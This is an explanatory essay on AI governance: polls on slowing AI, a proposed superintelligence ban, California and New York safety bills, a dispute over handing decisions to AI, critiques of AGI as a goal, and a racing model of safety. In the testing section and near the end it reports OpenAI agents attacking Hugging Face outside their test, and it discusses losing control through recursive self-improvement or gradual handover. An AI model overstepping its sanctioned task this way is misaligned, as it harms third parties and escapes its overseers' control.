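Two of the most detailed surveys come from organisations that take a position on AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, released *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll by the consulting firm Bryson Gillette. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. News organisations and universities have less at stake. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of development,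 in a poll the Los Angeles Times covered in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University asked what should happen next, according to *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report by El Balad. Fox News asked voters to choose between caution and speed, as Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

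| Pollster | When, and whom | The choice | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bryson Gillette, for FLI | Sept–Oct 2025, 2,000 adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once shown to be safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or faster |
| Fox News | Dec 2025, registered voters | Careful development, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
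| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on stronger systems, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| AP-NORC | Oct 2026, adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Quinnipiac | Autumn 2026, Americans | Pause until safety can be assessed, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |

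The survey described a ban on AI stronger than today's systems that would last until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no rules, 63% of voters chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was strict rules. A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure, and a lobbyist the second. Yet when the AI Policy Institute asked the same people whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, 82% agreed. That proposal is close to the ban, but it only named smarter-than-human AI and was offered without a competing policy. People also tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they don't hear the other side.

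In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% said businesses should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, rather than rush and risk mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. That wording strongly favors caution. The Fox question is a better test because it gives a reason for speed, competition with China. Respondents still chose caution by about four to one.

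The FLI poll also has problems. Before asking about superhuman AI, its interviewers described the technology, mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and told people that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Some respondents probably misread a double negative, since 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason *not* to develop the technology. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, then announced that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure presumably counts everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, so it would include people who were unsure. The 64% figure is a sounder summary. It combines the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI with the about 34% who would allow it once developers had shown it to be safe.

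Polls without a campaign behind them also find support for slowing AI development. Quinnipiac's first two answers add up to 77% who want development to slow or stop for a while. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a figure of 71% from The Economist and YouGov in May. That is a little higher than AP-NORC's figure in October, but two polls by different pollsters with different samples can't establish a trend. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also says in its headline that Americans want to slow development, not stop it.

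Trust in the companies is low. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and a Bentley University and Gallup poll found that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Voters in the AI Policy Institute survey preferred that government rather than companies set safety standards, by 62% to 24%. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists to decide whether and how to build advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth overall, but first among the 15% who knew least about what AI can already do.

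Public distrust of the labs doesn't mean people agree on who should decide instead. Voters in the Fox poll were divided over who should regulate, and few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI. People also have conflicting goals. Quinnipiac found that 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, although 81% put safety ahead of staying in front. Still, a lab can't plausibly claim that the American public has tacitly approved the current pace.

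### A prohibition with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, which turns the demand for consent into a policy proposal. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project must have "strong public buy-in".

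The early signatories of the call for a ban on superintelligence were an unusual mixture. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, alongside Hinton and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. FLI's own account, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also listed five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The total had passed 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

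The second condition goes further than the 2023 statement on extinction, which said only that the risk should be a priority. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would continue until the public wanted it lifted. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. His description fits the first condition but leaves out the second, which concerns public support rather than safety.

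Neither condition comes with a test. "Strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress. A poll would be a poor choice, because answers in the June 2026 survey moved by 42 points depending on which alternative was offered. The condition also doesn't specify whether the public means Americans or everyone. A lab could reasonably complain that it can't meet a standard nobody has defined. But the conditions can be made more precise, and a legislature that lifted or refused to lift such a ban would have decided whether superintelligence should be built, which no legislature has yet done.

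A ban that scientists alone could lift by consensus would not satisfy every critic. In *The boomer-doomer divide within OpenAI, explained by Karen Hao*, Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, told Brinkhof that AI's enthusiasts and its alarmists both spread the idea that it "deserves to be controlled by a tiny group of people".

### Marches and bills

Far fewer people have joined street protests over AI than tell pollsters they are worried about it. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. On 21 November 2026 campaigners held a March Against AI Extinction in London.

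The next day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving. An Anthropic mathematician had just claimed that the company's AI model, Claude, had helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), nobody had yet checked the proof. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times more capable than humans. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and wanted the whole industry to act "meaningfully" differently.

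Politicians took this as a reason to intervene. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. Senator Bernie Sanders asked the new Democratic majority for both measures, along with a national moratorium on data centres. In September he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee AI.

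Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of Wang's post but pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. In a follow-up that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes, Wang pointed to Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and its signature on the voluntary White House accord. He added that Zuckerberg wants every lab to use most of its computing power to serve customers rather than for self-improvement. These answers are about how Meta behaves, while Fithian's complaint was that industry leaders would still be the ones deciding.

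Not all elected officials want limits on AI. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. His position is the best evidence the labs have of democratic permission, at least in the United States, but it is weak. The 2024 election was not a vote on superintelligence, and the AP-NORC poll found that 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles AI.

### "Governments should decide"

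Labs usually agree with the principle behind the charge. Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions, and Amodei, who has already called for mandatory testing, published legislative proposals on 30 November 2026. Officials have sometimes put the responsibility back on the labs. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wants the labs to answer for their risks.

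The reply is credible only if, when a real bill is being considered, the companies let governments decide. Three state bills show how they behaved.

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the strictest. Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train would have had to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued over violations that caused or imminently threatened serious harm.

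OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Wiener replied that the bill would cover any company doing business in the state, wherever its staff lived, and that Kwon hadn't criticised any of its provisions. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly asked for regulation and was now opposing it. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta argued that it would make developers liable for what other people did with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

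Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, including one to reduce the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After Wiener accepted many of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he wasn't certain. Some safety advocates complained that Anthropic had weakened the bill and then did not endorse it. Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass it. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs also supported it. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

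Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was less demanding. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements, which it said would avoid duplicate rules. Critics saw the proposal as a way around California's rules. Meta called the law a positive step. The month before, it had set up a political committee to support California candidates friendly to AI.

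Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small advocacy group that backed SB 53, also accused OpenAI of intimidation in the fight over the bill. He said the company had used its lawsuit with Musk to subpoena his private messages about it. Kwon answered that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group. That may explain asking about Encode's funding, but it's a weaker reason for demanding messages about a state bill.

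The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, said he had written it to exclude them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and removed the ban on risky releases. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and asked Congress to follow.

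Political spending followed the bills. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future as an individual. The group wants one national framework instead of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

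The preference for federal law is reasonable, since a model released in Texas also affects Californians. It is harder to accept from a company that wants states to refrain from regulating before Congress has acted. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills, when no comparable federal law existed. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute survey would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20% would let them continue indefinitely. Altman's position on federal rules has also changed. In 2023 he suggested to the Senate that a federal agency should license the most capable models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

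Anthropic's record matches its public statements better than OpenAI's or Meta's, though it also bargained for weaker enforcement. All three have been more willing to accept laws that make them publish information than laws that would let a state hold them liable or stop a release. Even SB 1047 would only have regulated AI development. Of the American bills described here, only Sanders and Casar's puts to legislators the question of whether anyone should build superintelligence.

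### The "handover" dispute

Three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that many at Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. She relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions and on years of public remarks by Amodei.

The remarks differ in how far they endorse giving AI control. In a New York Times interview in February 2026, Amodei said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That is a narrow recommendation. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even where they decide less well. In 2024 he forecast that AI systems would lead research and order humans around. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he suggested, only as one possibility, an economy in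 which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Mills also mentions an old company slide, which came out in litigation, describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Amodei answered the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said that turning over governance to AI was "a terrible idea". He wrote that people have defended autocracy for millennia by claiming it makes better decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he would not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same argument rules out government by AI.

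He separated this from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which his view is mixed. The distinction deals with most of Mills's examples, but not with the economy run by AI systems, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Castro (2026) observed in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the two questions are becoming harder to keep apart.

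Ball had already described how one could turn into the other, in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI lecture in which he again speaks for himself. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people with AI to help them. Human managers would only slow it down, so its owners have a strong reason to hand control to the AI systems. If competitors do the same, people lose control of commerce through a long series of sensible business decisions, without anyone having to intend it or getting to vote on it.

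Altman and Wang both rejected the idea of a handover. Earlier in November, Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Amodei accused unnamed rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed. The accusation has some force against OpenAI, given how its Charter still defines AGI. However, everyone in the quarrel had a commercial interest. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares dipped below their first-day price on the day of Amodei's post (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

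Amodei's argument against autocracy can also be made against the labs. If good decisions can't make up for a lack of legitimacy, then a careful company that decides for everyone has the same defect as a wise dictator. He could answer that building a product isn't governing, which is true of most products, but recursive self-improvement is a harder case. Amodei accepts that "we may want limits" on it, and Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision. Yet the company's filing for its share sale put Claude's share of contributions to its code at over 90% in September, and Amodei hasn't said where the limit should be. He wants society, governments, companies and individuals to share such decisions, but each lab sets its own limit until there is a law.

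## Whether human-level AI is the wrong goal

Some critics worry that a country could vote for AGI, build it without an accident, and still regret it. Many of them doubt that AI will ever wipe out humanity. They object to building one system that can do almost anything a person can, when researchers could build many tools for specific tasks.

### Testing a machine with no stated use

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the DAIR research institute, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make the engineering version of this objection in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Their argument is roughly as follows.

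1. To test whether a machine is safe, engineers need to know what it is for and the conditions it will work in.
2. A system meant to do any task in any setting has no particular use and no particular conditions.
3. So nobody can properly test it for safety.

The first premise describes ordinary practice. A lift maker tests a lift for a stated load, and a drug company tests a drug at a stated dose in patients with a stated illness. The reason is statistical. A machine that fails on average once in every 1,000 runs has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. So if a machine does complete 3,000 runs without failing, an engineer can be fairly confident that its true failure rate is below one in 1,000, provided the test runs resembled the conditions of use. If people may ask the system to do anything, nobody knows which conditions to sample, and 3,000 successes at tidying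 spreadsheets can't be used to estimate how often it would fail at running a power grid.

Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits that advice because chemists know what a right answer looks like and can check it against measured structures. A narrow system can also be powerful. Shah and colleagues say AlphaFold understands proteins far better than any human does.

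Computers are an awkward case for the argument. A laptop has no single purpose, and nobody tests it on every program it might run. Instead, engineers check general-purpose parts against a specification and check each risky use separately. The chip maker checks that the processor carries out each instruction as specified, and whoever uses that processor to control an aircraft's brakes then has to show that the brakes are safe.

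Some of this applies to AI. A hospital could test a general model on reading scans and use it for nothing else. But no document specifies the correct output for every request a model might receive. An ordinary computer also follows a program that somebody wrote, whereas the labs want systems that decide for themselves how to do tasks lasting days or weeks. Checking each use separately works only if the system stays within that use, and OpenAI's agents went outside their test when they attacked Hugging Face.

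People are general-purpose too, and hospitals hire surgeons without testing them in every situation. But a surgeon's licence covers limited work, and hospitals know from long experience what mistakes surgeons tend to make. In addition, a flaw in a widely copied model could appear in many copies at once, which doesn't happen with one surgeon's bad habit.

The labs' main answer is to test what a system can do, regardless of its purpose. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter who asks or in what setting. This is a good answer for weak systems, and it shows that the critics' conclusion is too sweeping. But it stops working once the model has the dangerous ability, because the lab must then show that the model won't use it, or that the safeguards will hold whatever a user tries, and the range of conditions to test is again unlimited. A list of dangerous abilities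 also covers only the dangers somebody thought of. Shah and colleagues accept that developers can't wait for severe harms before deciding how to prevent them, which rules out the usual remedy of learning from accidents.

The argument therefore puts the burden of proof on a lab that wants to build something much more capable than its staff. That lab can't rely on the system being unable to cause harm, and it hasn't said what test it would use instead. The argument doesn't prove that every general system is untestable.

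Gebru and Torres also trace a group of futurist movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, to Anglo-American eugenics. They call the group "TESCREAL", an acronym. They say the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. If they are right, that is a reason to distrust the builders' judgment about whose interests count. It is a weaker objection to the goal itself, since several founders of modern statistics were also eugenicists, and people of every political view now use their methods.

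### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) presented a broader critique at a leading machine-learning conference. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they argue that AGI worsens six existing problems in the field, which they call traps. Two of the sixteen authors work at Google. Another, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, explained the traps to policymakers in his own words in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), the source of several examples below.

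The *illusion of consensus* occurs when people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Salvaggio's example is a conversation between the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI. They began with a system that does "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio says the later description would also fit calculators and automated telephone switchboards.

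*Supercharging bad science* means a vague goal lets researchers count almost any result as progress. Salvaggio cites the claim that AI gets "10x better every six to nine months", which leaves unclear what is improving. He also complains that people treat a working product as proof of a theory. A bridge that bears a load is good engineering, he writes, but it doesn't confirm that bridges understand gravity.

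Researchers fall into *presuming value-neutrality* when they treat a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention "universal intelligence", a measure that DeepMind's Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. In simplified form it is

intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*,

where *V* is the reward the system can expect to earn in an environment and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight. A hospital ward takes far more bits to describe than noughts and crosses, so skill on the ward counts for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter could reply that they were defining a quantity and not telling anyone what to build. But anyone who adopts the measure as a goal also adopts its weights.

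A *goal lottery* occurs when money or luck, rather than merit, decides what a field pursues. The main example is OpenAI's definition of AGI, which depends on economically valuable work and so leaves out unpaid work such as caring for an ageing parent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on another test for AGI, which was whether a system could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

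*Generality debt* is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. It builds up when people put off a hard decision because a general system is supposed to handle it one day. Salvaggio's example is the experts who accept rising energy use now in the hope that AGI will tell us how to solve the climate crisis.

*Normalized exclusion* means that the people a technology will affect have no part in setting its goals. Salvaggio observes that labour unions have had little say over AGI, even though most of its developers expect it to transform work. He adds that students rarely train for a career they consider impossible or undesirable, so the people who go to work on AGI tend to believe in it already.

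The labs' conflicting definitions are good evidence for the first trap. The others are harder to blame on AGI in particular, since researchers were chasing benchmark scores and leaving out affected communities before anyone at OpenAI mentioned AGI. In Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Blili-Hamelin conceded that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI. The paper gives good reasons to think that a vague goal makes these problems worse, but it doesn't measure by how much.

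Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting more specific and more varied goals, involving more people in choosing them, and spreading computing power more evenly among different approaches. If the field insists on one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings, but that is even vaguer than AGI, and every lab already claims to be doing it. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, gave Hendrix a more useful example from her time at a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help particular people do particular things. Developers there could find out whether the product was working by asking the people who used it.

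### "The argument to end all other arguments"

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, made the political case against the goal in 2025. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a prize that large and vague takes priority over anything else people want to discuss.

AI Now gives the example of Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate by saying that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway. This implies that society should build more data centres and let AGI solve it. AI Now says that advocates of earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how the fix would work, whereas believers in AGI only have to say that it is coming. Someone who objects to a data centre's electricity use today then has to argue against a hypothetical technology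 that is supposed to solve everything.

AI Now thinks the pursuit of human-level AI helps the companies by giving governments an excuse to neglect the AI systems already affecting their citizens, and by keeping investors paying for ever larger models. Only a few companies have the data and computing power to build those models, and they would become even more powerful if they succeeded. It also thinks people with practical knowledge lose influence. Nurses and parents have fought for a say over AI in hospitals and classrooms, but it's harder for a nurse to claim expertise about a machine that will supposedly know everything.

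The institute also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan. The programme failed even by its own standards. Its failure is a fair warning about spending public money on a race, but it is weak evidence that today's methods will fail too.

AI Now shows that powerful people use the promise of AGI to brush off complaints. It is harder to show that governments would have acted without that promise, since they were also slow to regulate social media, and nobody used AGI to excuse that delay. Recent state laws give the institute some support. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly address severe harm from the largest models and offer little to a warehouse worker who loses a job because of a faulty scoring system.

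These criticisms can hold even if AGI is possible. Companies can exaggerate a technology that later works, and if AGI works, the worry about concentrated power becomes more serious.

### What AI researchers would put first

Critics of the goal often cite a 2025 survey in which 77% of AI researchers preferred something else to pursuing AGI. The survey appeared in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Its 475 respondents came from the society's community, and about a fifth were students. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

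Of the survey respondents, 77% prioritized "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% prioritized "the direct pursuit of AGI". Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other physical AI, so probably not all 475 respondents answered the AGI question.

The choice is also lopsided, because almost nobody opposes an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and putting it first doesn't mean giving up AGI. Altman or Amodei could choose that option without changing anything their companies do. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that most respondents either opposed a halt to AGI research lasting until researchers had methods for fully controlling such systems, or thought nobody could enforce one. The survey therefore shows that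 many researchers don't regard AGI as the field's overriding aim, but not that they want the labs to abandon it.

In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This was a forecast rather than a preference, and they made it before the results of 2026.

### The replies, and the results of 2026

The best reply to the critics is that general systems have turned out to be useful. One model can now translate a contract, explain a diagnosis and repair a spreadsheet. Researchers limited to defined tasks would probably have built a separate program for each job, and might not have discovered how much a model gains from training on all of them together.

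This is a strong case for general tools, but the labs want to go further. A chatbot that waits for a request already provides many of the benefits of generality. To justify the goal in OpenAI's Charter, a lab would also have to explain why the system should be highly autonomous and outperform people at most paid work. The usual explanation is that such a system would speed up science. AlphaFold suggests that narrow tools can provide some of that speedup, though nobody knows how much.

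Another reply is that AGI is no longer too vague to measure. *Levels of AGI* grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues liken it to the standard levels of driving automation and agree that it avoids some of the traps they describe. *A Definition of AGI* gives each model a percentage score. These scales address the complaint that anyone can call anything a step towards AGI, but not the complaint about values, because whoever designs a scale decides what counts and how much. Measuring how close AGI is also doesn't show that anyone should want to reach it.

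The results of 2026 most weaken the claim that AGI is only hype. AI Now wrote in 2025 that the mythology of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models", which it said could only reflect, compress or remix what people had already made. That is now hard to reconcile with the evidence. Claude contributes most of Anthropic's code by the company's own count, though the count doesn't measure the code's quality. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence, since no company would have chosen it as publicity. Such systems can do complicated things that nobody asked for, whether or not anyone calls them intelligent.

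The AAAI forecast may still prove right, because the labs have changed their methods as well as their scale, and coding is only one part of human ability. But critics can no longer base their case on the claim that AGI is a fantasy.

The rest of the critique holds up better. The testing argument grows stronger as systems do more on their own, because capability tests reassure people only while systems lack the capability being tested. The worry about concentrated power also grows. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal show how to object to the goal without assuming that it will fail. They note that the builders are openly trying to create AGI and expect to succeed within two to five years, and that even some prominent sceptics don't rule it out this decade. They argue that the public should therefore decide now whether democracies ought to allow the attempt, because it may not get another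 chance.

### Why the critics quarrel with one another

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell that warned about biased training data, energy use, and readers mistaking language models' fluent text for understanding. But within days the four researchers published a statement criticising the letter.

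They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as ways to identify synthetic media, but objected that it focused on imagined, powerful machines and overlooked what companies were already doing. They cited exploited workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems and to answer for the results. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from the people who make and sell the products.

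AI Now goes further and says that people who warn of extinction have helped the industry as much as anyone. It argues that calling a product dangerous enough to end the world makes it sound powerful, which attracts users and investors, and encourages Washington to treat AI as an arms race with China. The AAAI panel questioned whether companies benefit from a story in which their technology ends humanity, but agreed that a sense of inevitability can discourage any response. The warnings could still be true even if they help sales.

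The two sides agree on some points. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern neural networks, blames the race partly on the self-interest of companies and countries, much as *Stochastic Parrots* does. The AAAI panel pointed out that both sides have campaigned against autonomous weapons. It also said that treating safety as a future concern and ethics as a present one is misleading, since AI can be unsafe today and building something with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical. In the AAAI survey, 56% of respondents wanted the two sides to coordinate more effectively.

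Opinion within one field can be just as mixed. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a late-2022 survey of 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the professional body for research on language and computers. Of those surveyed, 58% considered AGI a concern and 36% thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. Two-thirds of the respondents were men and 58% were from the United States, so they were not representative of the people AI affects.

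The camps would disagree about a lab that solved alignment. Bengio writes that solving both the control of AI and the coordination of its developers would bring a good chance of immense benefits. In Gebru and Torres's view, even a perfectly obedient AGI would centralise power if a few companies controlled it. Solving alignment might even make that worse, since the system would reliably do what its owners wanted.

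## Whether profit and competition crowd out safety

Critics who expect the owners of powerful AI to neglect safety give two reasons, often without distinguishing them. One is greed, because the people in charge want money and precautions cost money. The other is competition, which can push even people who care about safety to skip precautions, because a rival who skips them may finish first.

The remedy depends on whether greed or competition is the problem. New owners could reform a greedy lab. But if the problem is competition, putting well-intentioned owners in charge of every lab would change little, because they would still face the same rivals.

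Greed alone does not easily explain what some of the leaders have done with their own money. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, and the company's restructuring two years later gave him none. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of Anthropic's seven founders, worth a little over $20 billion per founder at November's offer price. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That would leave each with about $4 billion, so money may still be a motive, but people who wanted only money would be unlikely to make that pledge. The leaders could also be motivated by power or by a desire to be first.

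The argument from competition works whatever the leaders want, which makes it harder for the labs to answer.

### A race between two careful teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) put that argument into a small mathematical model. Each team has a capability level, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The safety level is also the chance that the team's AI will be safe if it is built first. Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

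A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing, and ranges from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the follower can overtake by being less careful. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower has to go just below *s* − *D* to win. It compares two outcomes:

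- if it overtakes, its AI is safe with a chance of about *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth *s* − *D*;
- if it stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with chance *s*, so staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − *e*).

The follower stays behind as long as *s* × (1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. So *D*/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still stay ahead. If its lead, *D*, is at least *e*, it can be completely safe.

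Suppose the lead is *D* = 0.2 and enmity is *e* = 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win with a level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. If the leader drops to 0.4, overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.2, so the follower has nothing to gain by overtaking. The leader settles at *s* = 0.4, with a 60% chance of disaster. If *e* is 1 instead, staying behind is worth nothing, so the follower will keep racing while it has any precautions left to drop. The leader has to drop to *s* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

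The model does not require any team to be greedy or indifferent to catastrophe. "Enmity" (*e*) is a slightly misleading name, since a team might mind losing because it wants the profits or because it sincerely believes its rival would misuse the AI, and the algebra is the same in both cases. A lab convinced that it alone can be trusted has a high *e*, which makes the race more dangerous in the model.

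Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is a random draw. If capability can be anything from 0 to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | If nobody knows any team's capability | If everyone knows every team's capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

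In this model, extra teams raise the risk, and so does knowledge of how the race stands, because a team that can see a rival close behind takes risks it would otherwise avoid. The labs announce test scores with almost every release, so they know roughly where they stand. This argument is about publishing capabilities and doesn't show that publishing safety results is dangerous. Risk falls when skill counts for more than corner-cutting. If capability can range up to 2, the risk for two hostile, well-informed teams drops from 67% to 42%.

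### What the model leaves out

None of these percentages is a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues call the model simple and suggest refinements, such as imprecise information, different levels of enmity between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. In their model, the race ends at a single moment with one winner, while real labs have sold AI models for years and the lead keeps changing.

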